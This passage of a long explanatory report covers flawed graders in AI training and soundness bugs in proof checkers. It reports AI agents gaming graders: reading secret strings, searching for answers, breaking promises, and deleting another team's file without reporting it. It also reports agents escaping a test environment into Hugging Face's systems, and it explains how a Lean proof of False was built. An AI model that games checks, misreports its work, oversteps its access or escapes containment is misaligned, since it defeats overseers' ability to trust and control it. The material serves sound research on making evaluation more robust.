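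OpenAI has described an error of this sort in its own training. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra source of reward, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

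### Are tests and answer keys more reliable?

For programming and mathematics, developers often replace human raters with a test suite or a list of correct answers. Flattery doesn't affect these graders, but they can still be wrong. The best public evidence on how often comes from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Companies keep most of their training environments private, but many work much like benchmarks.

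SWE-bench is a well-known benchmark in which a model repairs real bugs and tests check whether the repairs work. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote extra tests for it and found 345 faulty repairs that the original tests had passed. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software developers had checked by hand, was supposed to be more reliable. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those tasks, which found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4%. OpenAI had chosen tasks that its models often failed, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower, but it would be 16% even if the other 362 had no serious faults.

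Many of the faults OpenAI found in its audit made the tests reject correct repairs, for example by requiring a detail missing from the instructions. A model can't exploit a wrong rejection directly, but wrong rejections raise the share of wrong answers among those accepted. If the grader in the 2% example also rejected half of all correct answers, that share would rise from 66% to 80% at a 1% solving rate. Tests with hidden requirements also reward a model for guessing what the test contains instead of following the instructions.

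Answer keys contain errors too. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. It estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. This is partly because the organisers wanted questions that leading AI models got wrong, and when the official answer is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked as a mistake. The selection therefore favoured questions with wrong answers, even if the question writers were not unusually careless. Reviewers also did not have to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes.

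Even a grader with a correct answer key is unreliable if the model can get the answers without solving the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which a model passes by finding a secret string of text. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes came from cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the secret from the test system's files. Each model tried each task once per set of instructions, so the figures for individual models are rough, but the average across models is based on about 500 attempts.

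Cheating had looked rare in earlier audits. According to Kouremetis, the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of the records from one cybersecurity benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of all attempts and the other a share of passes. NIST also warns that its search tool may have missed cases. Still, a gap that large suggests that a clean audit can be very weak evidence for trusting a grader if nobody has measured how well the audit detects cheating.

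### Do models learn to aim at the grader?

Researchers call it reward-seeking when a model works out what a grader rewards and then does that. Such a model can score well with almost any grader, while a model that has learned separate tricks may need a new one for an unfamiliar grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves as its developers want as long as the grader rewards what they want.

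In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model puts the grader ahead of the users. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles. In one version of the documents, the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another, and in the other version the preferences are swapped. If the model's code follows the grader's supposed preference both times, the model is putting the grader first.

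The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please either the grader, the users or the company's leaders. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the documents set those three against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the increase doesn't look like a general rise in sensitivity to what the documents contained.

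Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The documents described a grader that rewarded either honesty or finishing the job, and company leaders who wanted the other. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the job | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
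|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The first kind of document made little difference to the late version, which had broken its promise about as often before it was trained on any documents. The second kind made it keep its promise most of the time. This suggests that graders that reward honesty could help, but that the model's honesty would last only as long as it expected a grader to reward it.

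Cheating on tests seems to make models more inclined to follow a grader's preferences in general. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. In the experiment on programming style, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. With another open model, Kimi K2.5, cheating raised the shift from 2 points to 15.

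These results may not apply to every model. The o3 versions had no safety training, unlike the models that companies release. The evidence for an increase was also mixed on two of the four main coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The effect may appear only in more capable models or after much more training, but one failed replication can't show which.

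Companies have seen other signs of it in released models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Why would reward-seeking spread?

One explanation borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average level into two parts. The selection part is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring, and the transmission part covers changes between parent and offspring. In AI training, reward takes the place of offspring. A trait that tends to occur in high-scoring answers becomes more common, whether or not it caused the high score. If a coding assistant's best sessions happen to end with cheerful summaries,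 training can make such summaries more common in its bad sessions too.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on a model learning to solve school math problems. The experiment followed three patterns in the model's internal activity: one initially associated with correct answers, one with wrong answers, and one neutral. The initial association matched the direction of each pattern's change but was a poorer guide to its size. The test was small, with three patterns and 20 training steps, and it measured activity inside the model rather than a habit such as cheating.

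*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general mathematical account of why traits spread in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. If a developer spreads 100 million attempts over a million environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward in about 100 attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn a reward in all 100 million. An earlier, simpler model, *Physics of RL*, had suggested that even if such reasoning is very rare at first, it can become dominant when training is varied enough.

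This is awkward for developers, because adding variety is a common remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson from a narrow set of tasks. Variety discourages narrow tricks, but it may strengthen reward-seeking unless some of the new environments reward the model for doing what people want when the grader appears to reward something else. It is hard to see how a grader could do that reliably.

### How often do current models cheat?

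The newest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tracker has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

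| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

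The table is good evidence that cheating is not an unavoidable result of training with imperfect graders. All the leading companies train their models heavily, yet the rates differ by a factor of almost 80. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that those companies do something that reduces cheating, though the scores can't show what.

A low score on a test of cheating is harder to interpret than a high one. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't easily train on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues publish examples of models that treated a conflict between grader and user as a trap and chose the user because they expected graders to reward that. A model that seeks only reward could therefore get a very low score.

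Other tests have found more cheating in OpenAI's models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a rate of 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Cheating depends on the task and on what the agent can access, so a rate from one set of scenarios is a poor estimate for another.

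### Can developers fix their graders?

Developers can repair a grader once they notice a fault, which helps but may move the problem elsewhere. Kouremetis tried telling models not to cheat, then listing forbidden methods and warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The strictest version cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Much of the remaining cheating had shifted from searching the internet to probing the test system, and four models cheated more than before. These tests changed the instructions, not the grader, but something similar could happen if developers block the easiest trick and leave a harder one available.

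Models don't always find ways to cheat, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that researchers first tried and failed to produce cheating by training two small Qwen 3 models on programming problems. Training can't reward a trick that a model never tries. This is reassuring about weak models, but less so about models that can find old bugs in operating systems, since test suites are also programs and can have bugs too.

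Combining graders can help a lot if they make different mistakes. On the task that the model solves 1% of the time, 66% of accepted answers are wrong when a single grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad ones. Requiring a second grader with the same error rate to accept each answer too cuts that share to about 4% if the graders' mistakes are independent, but only to 33% if a quarter of the bad answers that fool the first grader also fool the second. Training then rewards the bad answers that fool both, so the graders' shared blind spots matter more as training continues. Two AI judges built from the same model are an obvious combination to avoid.

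AI can also look for faults in graders before training starts, as CriticGPT did with human ratings. A suspected fault in a test suite is fairly easy to confirm, because anyone can write a bad answer and see whether the suite accepts it. An AI judge's verdict on an essay or a piece of research cannot be checked this way. It is harder to decide how far to rely on AI systems that audit other models, but searching test suites for loopholes seems to be one of the better uses of the ability that found the old bugs. A proof checker can serve as a strict grader for mathematics, although a model could then learn to exploit bugs in the checker during training.

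Another method is to plant tasks that are easy to cheat on, which EleutherAI calls "canaries", and watch whether the model starts cheating. A task with no honest solution works especially well, since any pass must be a cheat or a fault in the grader. As with planted bugs, developers can plant only the kinds of loophole they have thought of. They also have to exclude canaries from the model's reward, or they will teach it to cheat.

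The most useful precaution is probably to keep some checks out of training. If a model improves just as much on a check it never trained against, the improvement is much more likely to be real. For the coding assistant, the company could train with a suite that counts files and reserve a separate comparison of the whole disk for testing. Each time developers adjust the training to fix a bad result on the reserved check, that check becomes a little less independent, so they will need new ones from time to time.

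Correcting a grader doesn't fix the models already trained with it. Once OpenBSD's programmers had corrected the SACK code, updating a machine removed the bug. But a coding assistant that learned to hide deleted files because of a faulty grader will keep hiding them after the grader is corrected, until the company retrains the assistant or goes back to an earlier version. Companies therefore need to record which graders they used to train each model, so that when they find an old error in a grader, they know which models to examine.

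## Can a machine-checked proof be trusted if the checker has bugs?

A proof checker is a program, so like an operating system, it can contain errors that go unnoticed for years. In 2026, people using AI systems found several such errors in proof checkers. Machine-checked proofs still deserve more trust than proofs that only people have read, at least when several separately written checkers accept them. The case for trusting them is weaker if whoever wrote the proof could have searched the checkers for faults first, as an AI system can.

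### Why a small checker is supposed to be enough

Checking a proof is mechanical and can be much easier than finding one. Proof assistants, the programs people use to write formal proofs, take advantage of this. Most of a proof assistant can be large, complex and unreliable, as long as a much smaller part, called the kernel, checks every step of the proof it produces. Logicians call this the de Bruijn criterion, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began building an early proof-checking system in the 1960s.

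If the kernel is correct, it doesn't matter whether a stranger or a language model wrote the proof. This is a large part of the appeal of formal proof for work done by AI.

The guarantee depends entirely on the kernel, and a single soundness bug there is enough to destroy it. Suppose a checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 48,000 gives 0 = 48,000, so one could prove that a coding assistant that deleted 48,000 files had deleted none. One could also prove any other statement, because in standard logic a contradiction implies everything. Logicians write the simplest false statement as False, and people usually demonstrate a soundness bug with a "proof of False".

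Such a bug doesn't make earlier theorems wrong. It means that the checker's acceptance no longer shows, on its own, that they are right.

Proof checkers are also unusually good targets for an AI bug search, because the AI can confirm that it has found a bug by getting the checker to accept a proof of False.

### What did AI systems find in the kernels?

Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to look for proofs of False in two popular proof assistants, Rocq and Lean. The search produced seven in Rocq, three in unofficial Lean checkers, and none in Lean's official kernel.

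In July 2026, despite the clean verdict on Lean's official kernel, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in it with the help of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel didn't check certain definitions for loose variables, placeholders that don't refer to anything. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a hostile metaprogram could use this bug, number 14484, to get any statement accepted. Metaprograms are code that runs while Lean processes a file, and mathematicians often use them to add notation or automate dull steps.

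This bug added little danger because a hostile metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could already cheat in cruder ways. For proofs that might be fraudulent, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which runs the untrusted code in an isolated environment, extracts the finished proof as plain data, and checks that it proves the intended statement. Bug 14484 did not affect people who used comparator.

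A bug that did affect them became public within days.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. According to the conjecture, repeating this always leads to 1, whatever the starting number. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published a Lean file containing a supposed disproof. Lean's kernel accepted the file, and so did nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer in a different language.

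In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained what had gone wrong. Lean treats a statement as a type, which describes a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that every object in it has the right type.

Users can define new types, called inductive types, by listing the ways to build their objects. For example, a folder could consist of a name and a list of further folders. This type is nested because folders appear inside a list, which has its own definition. To handle it, Lean's kernel made a special version of the list definition for folders and checked that version.

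Some containers also carry a label that doesn't affect what they hold. The kernel dropped this label when it made its special version, so it never checked the label. An attacker could put a malformed expression there and build a proof of False from it. People writing ordinary proofs would not have run into this, because the part of Lean that translates their text for the kernel does check the label. Kumar's file bypassed that check by using a metaprogram to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

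Unlike the other checker, nanoda did check the label, but it had an unrelated bug. A Lean expression can contain an instruction to extract one part of an object, and the instruction names the object's type. The week-old version of nanoda that accepted the file didn't verify that name, so it accepted the malformed expression in the label.

Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda should have rejected the file. De Moura says Kumar, who used AI to produce the disproof, thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author carried over that part of the design. The faulty length calculation in EDK II spread in much the same way.

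Three days after the file appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, the security researcher Jonathan Brossard (2026) lists every version of Lean 4 up to that month as affected, so the bug had gone unnoticed for much longer than it took to fix.

### Bugs outside the kernel

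Two other discoveries sounded similar but did not involve the kernel. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes one of them. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression program in Lean and proved it correct. Gopinathan tested the program and found two faults. One was in behaviour that the specification didn't cover. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proofs were valid, but they assumed that the runtime worked.

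The security company Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to mark an absurdly short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct on screen. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the company traces this to a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text, and stresses that the kernel's soundness was not at fault. It found the problem while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

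Faults like these are easier to guard against than a kernel bug, because someone can check the finished proof on another machine with a different program. They still matter to anyone who looks only at the tick on the screen. A runtime bug could also affect any checker written in Lean.

### Do independent checkers help?

In March 2026, de Moura argued that independent checkers would catch bugs in Lean's kernel. Lean stores each proof as an object that anyone can check with their own program, so a false proof would go undetected only if every checker accepted it.

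The events of July are mixed evidence for this. Kumar's file got past two separately written checkers. But after it appeared, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura lists six resulting fixes and says that nanoda caught all the mistakes behind them, some of which were harmless. Five of the kernel fixes described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) concern definite soundness faults. Two of these faults, including the Collatz bug, could fool people who used comparator without an additional checker.

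De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. That is a fair conclusion about accidental errors, because the six mistakes arose independently of nanoda and nanoda would have stopped all of them. The Collatz file is the only case here in which somebody built a proof to pass both programs, and it succeeded. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns users that one proof can exploit a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in the external checker at the same time.

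Lawrence Paulson, a long-standing developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, is more sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days before de Moura's account appeared, he said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that had got through a kernel. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either when the first one breaks down. The six mistakes weaken this criticism, because nanoda would have rejected proofs that used them. They don't completely refute it, because Selsam found them by examining the kernel, not by noticing that nanoda disagreed with it.

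Paulson's other complaint, that Lean's kernel does too much, is stronger. Systems such as Isabelle and HOL Light start with a few basic principles and construct inductive types from them, outside the kernel. A mistake in that construction can make it fail, but can't make the kernel accept something false. Lean and Rocq build inductive types into the kernel, which is far less work for their designers but puts complicated bookkeeping in the one place that has to be right. Paulson points out that some of Rocq's soundness bugs came from recursive functions handled in its kernel, much as Lean's came from nested types.

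Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Paulson acknowledges, so a smaller kernel does not guarantee soundness. De Moura replies that the Collatz bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. This is true, but Paulson argues that a kernel that does less has fewer places for such mistakes. Lean's developers seem to partly agree, since they are now working on simpler kernels.

### What is a second checker worth?

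Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed a way to calculate the value of a second safeguard that might be perfect. Most software has a failure rate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. But a sufficiently simple program might have no faults of the relevant kind, in which case it will never fail. Nobody can be certain that a program has no such faults, but one can estimate the probability that it has none, called the probability of perfection.

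Suppose that two checkers must both accept a proof. Checker A accepts a randomly chosen false proof with probability p. Checker B contains some soundness bug with probability q, so its probability of perfection is 1 − q. If B is perfect, it never accepts a false proof. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. Therefore:

chance that both accept a false proof ≤ p × q

If p is 1 in 10,000 and q is 5%, the chance is at most 1 in 200,000.

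Two checkers may fail on the same proofs, just as separately written versions of a program tend to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would not give a valid chance that both fail. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem because q is the probability that B has a bug, not the rate at which B fails. Whether B has a bug was settled before the proof arrived, so it can't depend on which proof a random draw produces.

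The argument holds only if false proofs are drawn at random, and someone searching for a proof that A will wrongly accept isn't drawing at random. If A has a soundness bug and that person finds it, they can submit a false proof that exploits it. For that proof, p is 1, and the limit on the chance of being fooled rises from 1 in 200,000 to 5%.

The searcher still has to get past B, which is possible only if B also has a bug and one file can exploit both. If A has a 20% chance of containing a bug and B a 5% chance, and these chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both have bugs. That is reasonable protection, but 1% is 2,000 times higher than 1 in 200,000. Even 1% may be too optimistic, because programmers copy each other's designs, as with lean4lean, and find the same parts of the logic difficult.

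Adding checkers helps, because the searcher needs a usable bug in every one. If five checkers each had an independent 20% chance of a bug, all five would have one about 0.03% of the time. But an inconsistency in Lean's logic itself would affect even correct checkers. If there were a 1% chance of one, no number of checkers for that logic would bring the total risk below 1%. Littlewood and Rushby likewise use a separate probability for doubts that would affect both safeguards at once.

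Once a bug in one checker is known, anyone trying to get a false proof past both checkers needs to find only a matching bug in the other, for as long as people keep using the old version. Lean's developers therefore now track new versions of nanoda daily for comparator's public website, which runs nanoda by default.

### Would an AI system cheat this way?

Kumar's file was a demonstration. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used it to promote a new company that relies on Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

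There is still reason to expect models to exploit such bugs, because AI developers use Lean as a grader in training, and a model that stumbled on a proof of False could get full marks for every theorem. De Moura expects more bugs of this kind. According to Brossard, he wrote "This is going to keep happening" when the Collatz bug came to light.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, somebody posts an AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and they take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw could be either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement.

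Max argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and wonders whether some of the bugs OpenAI reported were found because a model had exploited them during training. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematical library, also expects models to cheat but thinks people would notice. He reasons that an exploit has to remain in the finished proof, which is plain data that can't run code or be hidden from inspection, and that malformed objects tend to cause problems elsewhere. For example, Lean immediately reports an error if the faulty Collatz definition is written out as ordinary source code and given back to it.

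Thomas's argument is convincing for a short file that has already attracted suspicion. It is less convincing for a proof many millions of lines long, as Thomas partly concedes. During training, no expert examines each proof, and the grader has to reject a false one immediately. If the proof were caught two days later, the model would already have received the reward.

### Checkers that come with a proof

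Another approach is to prove that the checker is correct. In October 2026, Lean began to ship with two such checkers, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of False.

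This deals with both programming mistakes in the checker and the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent, but some trust is still needed. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. This is unlikely to happen by accident, since the proof would have to contain an error that happened to match the bug. That possibility is harder to dismiss if one suspects the AI model that wrote the proof of deception, although other checkers can check the same proof. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, but most mathematicians already assume this.

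Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where Gopinathan had found the memory overflow. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust, creating con-ron, and used a separate tool to prove that con-ron follows the same checking method. Because the two checkers run on different supporting software, a fault in one compiler is unlikely to affect both.

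con-leche, which has a correctness proof, executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks Lean's main mathematical library in under two minutes. Users can now run all the bundled checkers with one command.

### How does this compare with human review?

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and might not understand it.

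Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how the checks stood that evening:

| Checker | Relation to Lean's official kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | The official kernel, run separately | Accepted all 175,187 parts |
| nanoda | Separately written in Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean | Closely follows the official design | Accepted all parts, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
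| con-leche, newest version | Separately written, with a correctness proof | Accepted in about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, released versions | As above | Declined, because they didn't support one type in the proof |

A checker should decline a proof when it meets something it can't handle, and declining isn't a sign of an error in the proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof. The communities certified the proof as correct, and by then dozens of people had also compiled it themselves.

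Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, the version Trail of Bits had used to display a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A tick on the screen would therefore have been poor evidence that the proof was correct. The checks were much better evidence because they ran on an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could interfere with them.

For a false proof to pass all of these checkers, a single file would have had to exploit a fault in each of them, including one with a proof that it has no such fault. That is very unlikely, and certainly less likely than a group of human referees all missing something when they check the same long argument for the same kind of mistake.

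Machine checking is also easier to repeat. If a code reviewer missed an important class of bugs, someone has to reread everything else that person reviewed, but if a kernel has a bug, people can fix it and rerun the old proofs. Brossard advises anyone who uses Lean for security-critical work to recheck their proofs with the fixed kernel. The known false theorems from the 2026 bugs, such as the Collatz disproof and 0 = 1, are demonstrations, not results that mathematicians had relied on.

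OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers add very little evidence to this comparison. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with Lean code, and that the three papers later withdrawn over a sign error were all among those without it. But three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

The Riemann proof also received exceptional attention. According to Xena, people had not yet systematically done the necessary tests for many of the OpenAI papers with Lean code. The first is whether the code states the theorem that the paper claims, which no checker can settle. Large proofs need powerful computers too. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and the author could compile the code only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with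 96 processor cores.

A careful company would treat an AI-written proof about the coding assistant's gatekeeper program much as Lean's users treated the Riemann proof. It would export the proof, run current versions of several checkers on it, and keep the file so it can repeat the check whenever somebody reports a new bug. A proof about a small gatekeeper should be short enough to check quickly, but proofs about larger systems may not be. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that external checkers, as currently run, can't handle proofs of that size.

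## What does a correct proof leave open when the specification may be wrong?

A proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, so a proof can pass even when the specification is wrong. People have to judge whether the theorem describes what they want and whether the mathematical model of the machine behaves like the real one.

Even a simple requirement takes some care to state precisely. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and it specifies that no number in the output may be larger than the next one. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. If the company adds that the output must be as long as the input, a program can still meet the specification by returning all zeros. If it also requires every number in the output to appear somewhere in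 the input, a program given 3, 1, 2 can still return 1, 1, 1.

For an input list a and an output list b of length n, two conditions finally do the job:

- b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ
- every number occurs in b exactly as often as it occurs in a

Only one output meets both requirements for any given input. But if the theorem covers only runs that finish, a program that runs forever could still satisfy it. And if the list holds customer records sorted by date, the specification doesn't determine the order of two records with the same date, which may or may not matter to the company.

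### How can a specification fail?

The early sorting specifications were too weak, meaning they allowed programs nobody wants. This kind of fault is hard to see by reading, because every line of a weak specification is true of a good program. The reader has to notice an omission, as with a missing branch in a safety case.

A specification can also be vacuous, meaning its conditions never hold, so any program satisfies it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that translated mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave it a deliberately wrong step, which claimed that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The translation declared x to be a natural number, but 3^x does not equal 5 for any natural number x. The translated theorem was therefore vacuously true, and a checker would correctly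 accept a proof of it even though the original step was wrong.

A specification can also be wrong about the machine that runs the program. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a proof of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. The program calculated the middle as (low + high)/2, which is correct for ordinary whole numbers. But many computer integers cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and with a list of more than about a billion items the sum can pass that limit and turn negative. The programmer Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years, and that it could affect sorting routines too.

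Finally, a specification can leave out the environment. A proof about a sorting routine may assume that no other program changes the list during the sort. A proof that a database survives a power cut may assume that the disk saves data when told to, which some disks don't do.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) reduces these problems to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, and the model gap is the difference between the real world and the proof's description of it. Because of these gaps, a proof that a program meets its written requirements in the modelled world does not show that it will do what its users want in the real one.

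Both gaps appeared when an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. It recomputed them when asked, which worked because the benchmark's values were predictable. Nobody had written down that the program must store the values it is given (a requirement gap), and real customers' data isn't predictable (a model gap).

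Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, and the world changes after the proof is finished. A driver update, for example, can reduce the memory available to a program that used to run well. The argument is convincing for a database or an AI service, but less so for sorting numbers, where a two-line specification captures nearly everything anyone wants from the output.

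### Where did earlier verified systems go wrong?

The best-known early case is a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 to let two computers confirm each other's identity. Anyone can encrypt a message for Alice or Bob, but only its recipient can read it. The core of the protocol has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob.
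2. Bob returns her number with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice, since only Alice could have read his number. In 1995, 17 years after the protocol was published, Gavin Lowe showed that Bob could be wrong. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user. Mallory decrypts Alice's first message and encrypts it again for Bob, posing as Alice. Mallory can't read Bob's reply but can forward it to Alice, who thinks Mallory wrote it. Alice decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Mallory, who passes it on to Bob. Lowe fixed this by adding Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice would notice that the reply came from someone other than Mallory.

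Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham had analysed the protocol in a formal logic in 1989 without finding the attack. They missed it because of the environment they assumed, not because of a mistake in their reasoning. They had stated that they considered hostile outsiders but not untrustworthy participants. As with the SACK bug in OpenBSD, the attack needed a message that no honest party would send.

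Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, provide a more encouraging case. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose central stages Xavier Leroy and others had proved correct. Yang and colleagues found wrong translations in its front end, which had no proof at the time. They also found two bugs in which CompCert produced a number too large for an instruction's 16-bit field. The mathematical model of the processor had omitted that limit, although the next tool in the chain caught the error. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong translations in the proved stages, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

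Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate as if they were one. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved program to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. One specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a version that sometimes charged a customer twice could have passed verification. One of the verification tools could report success when the prover had crashed.

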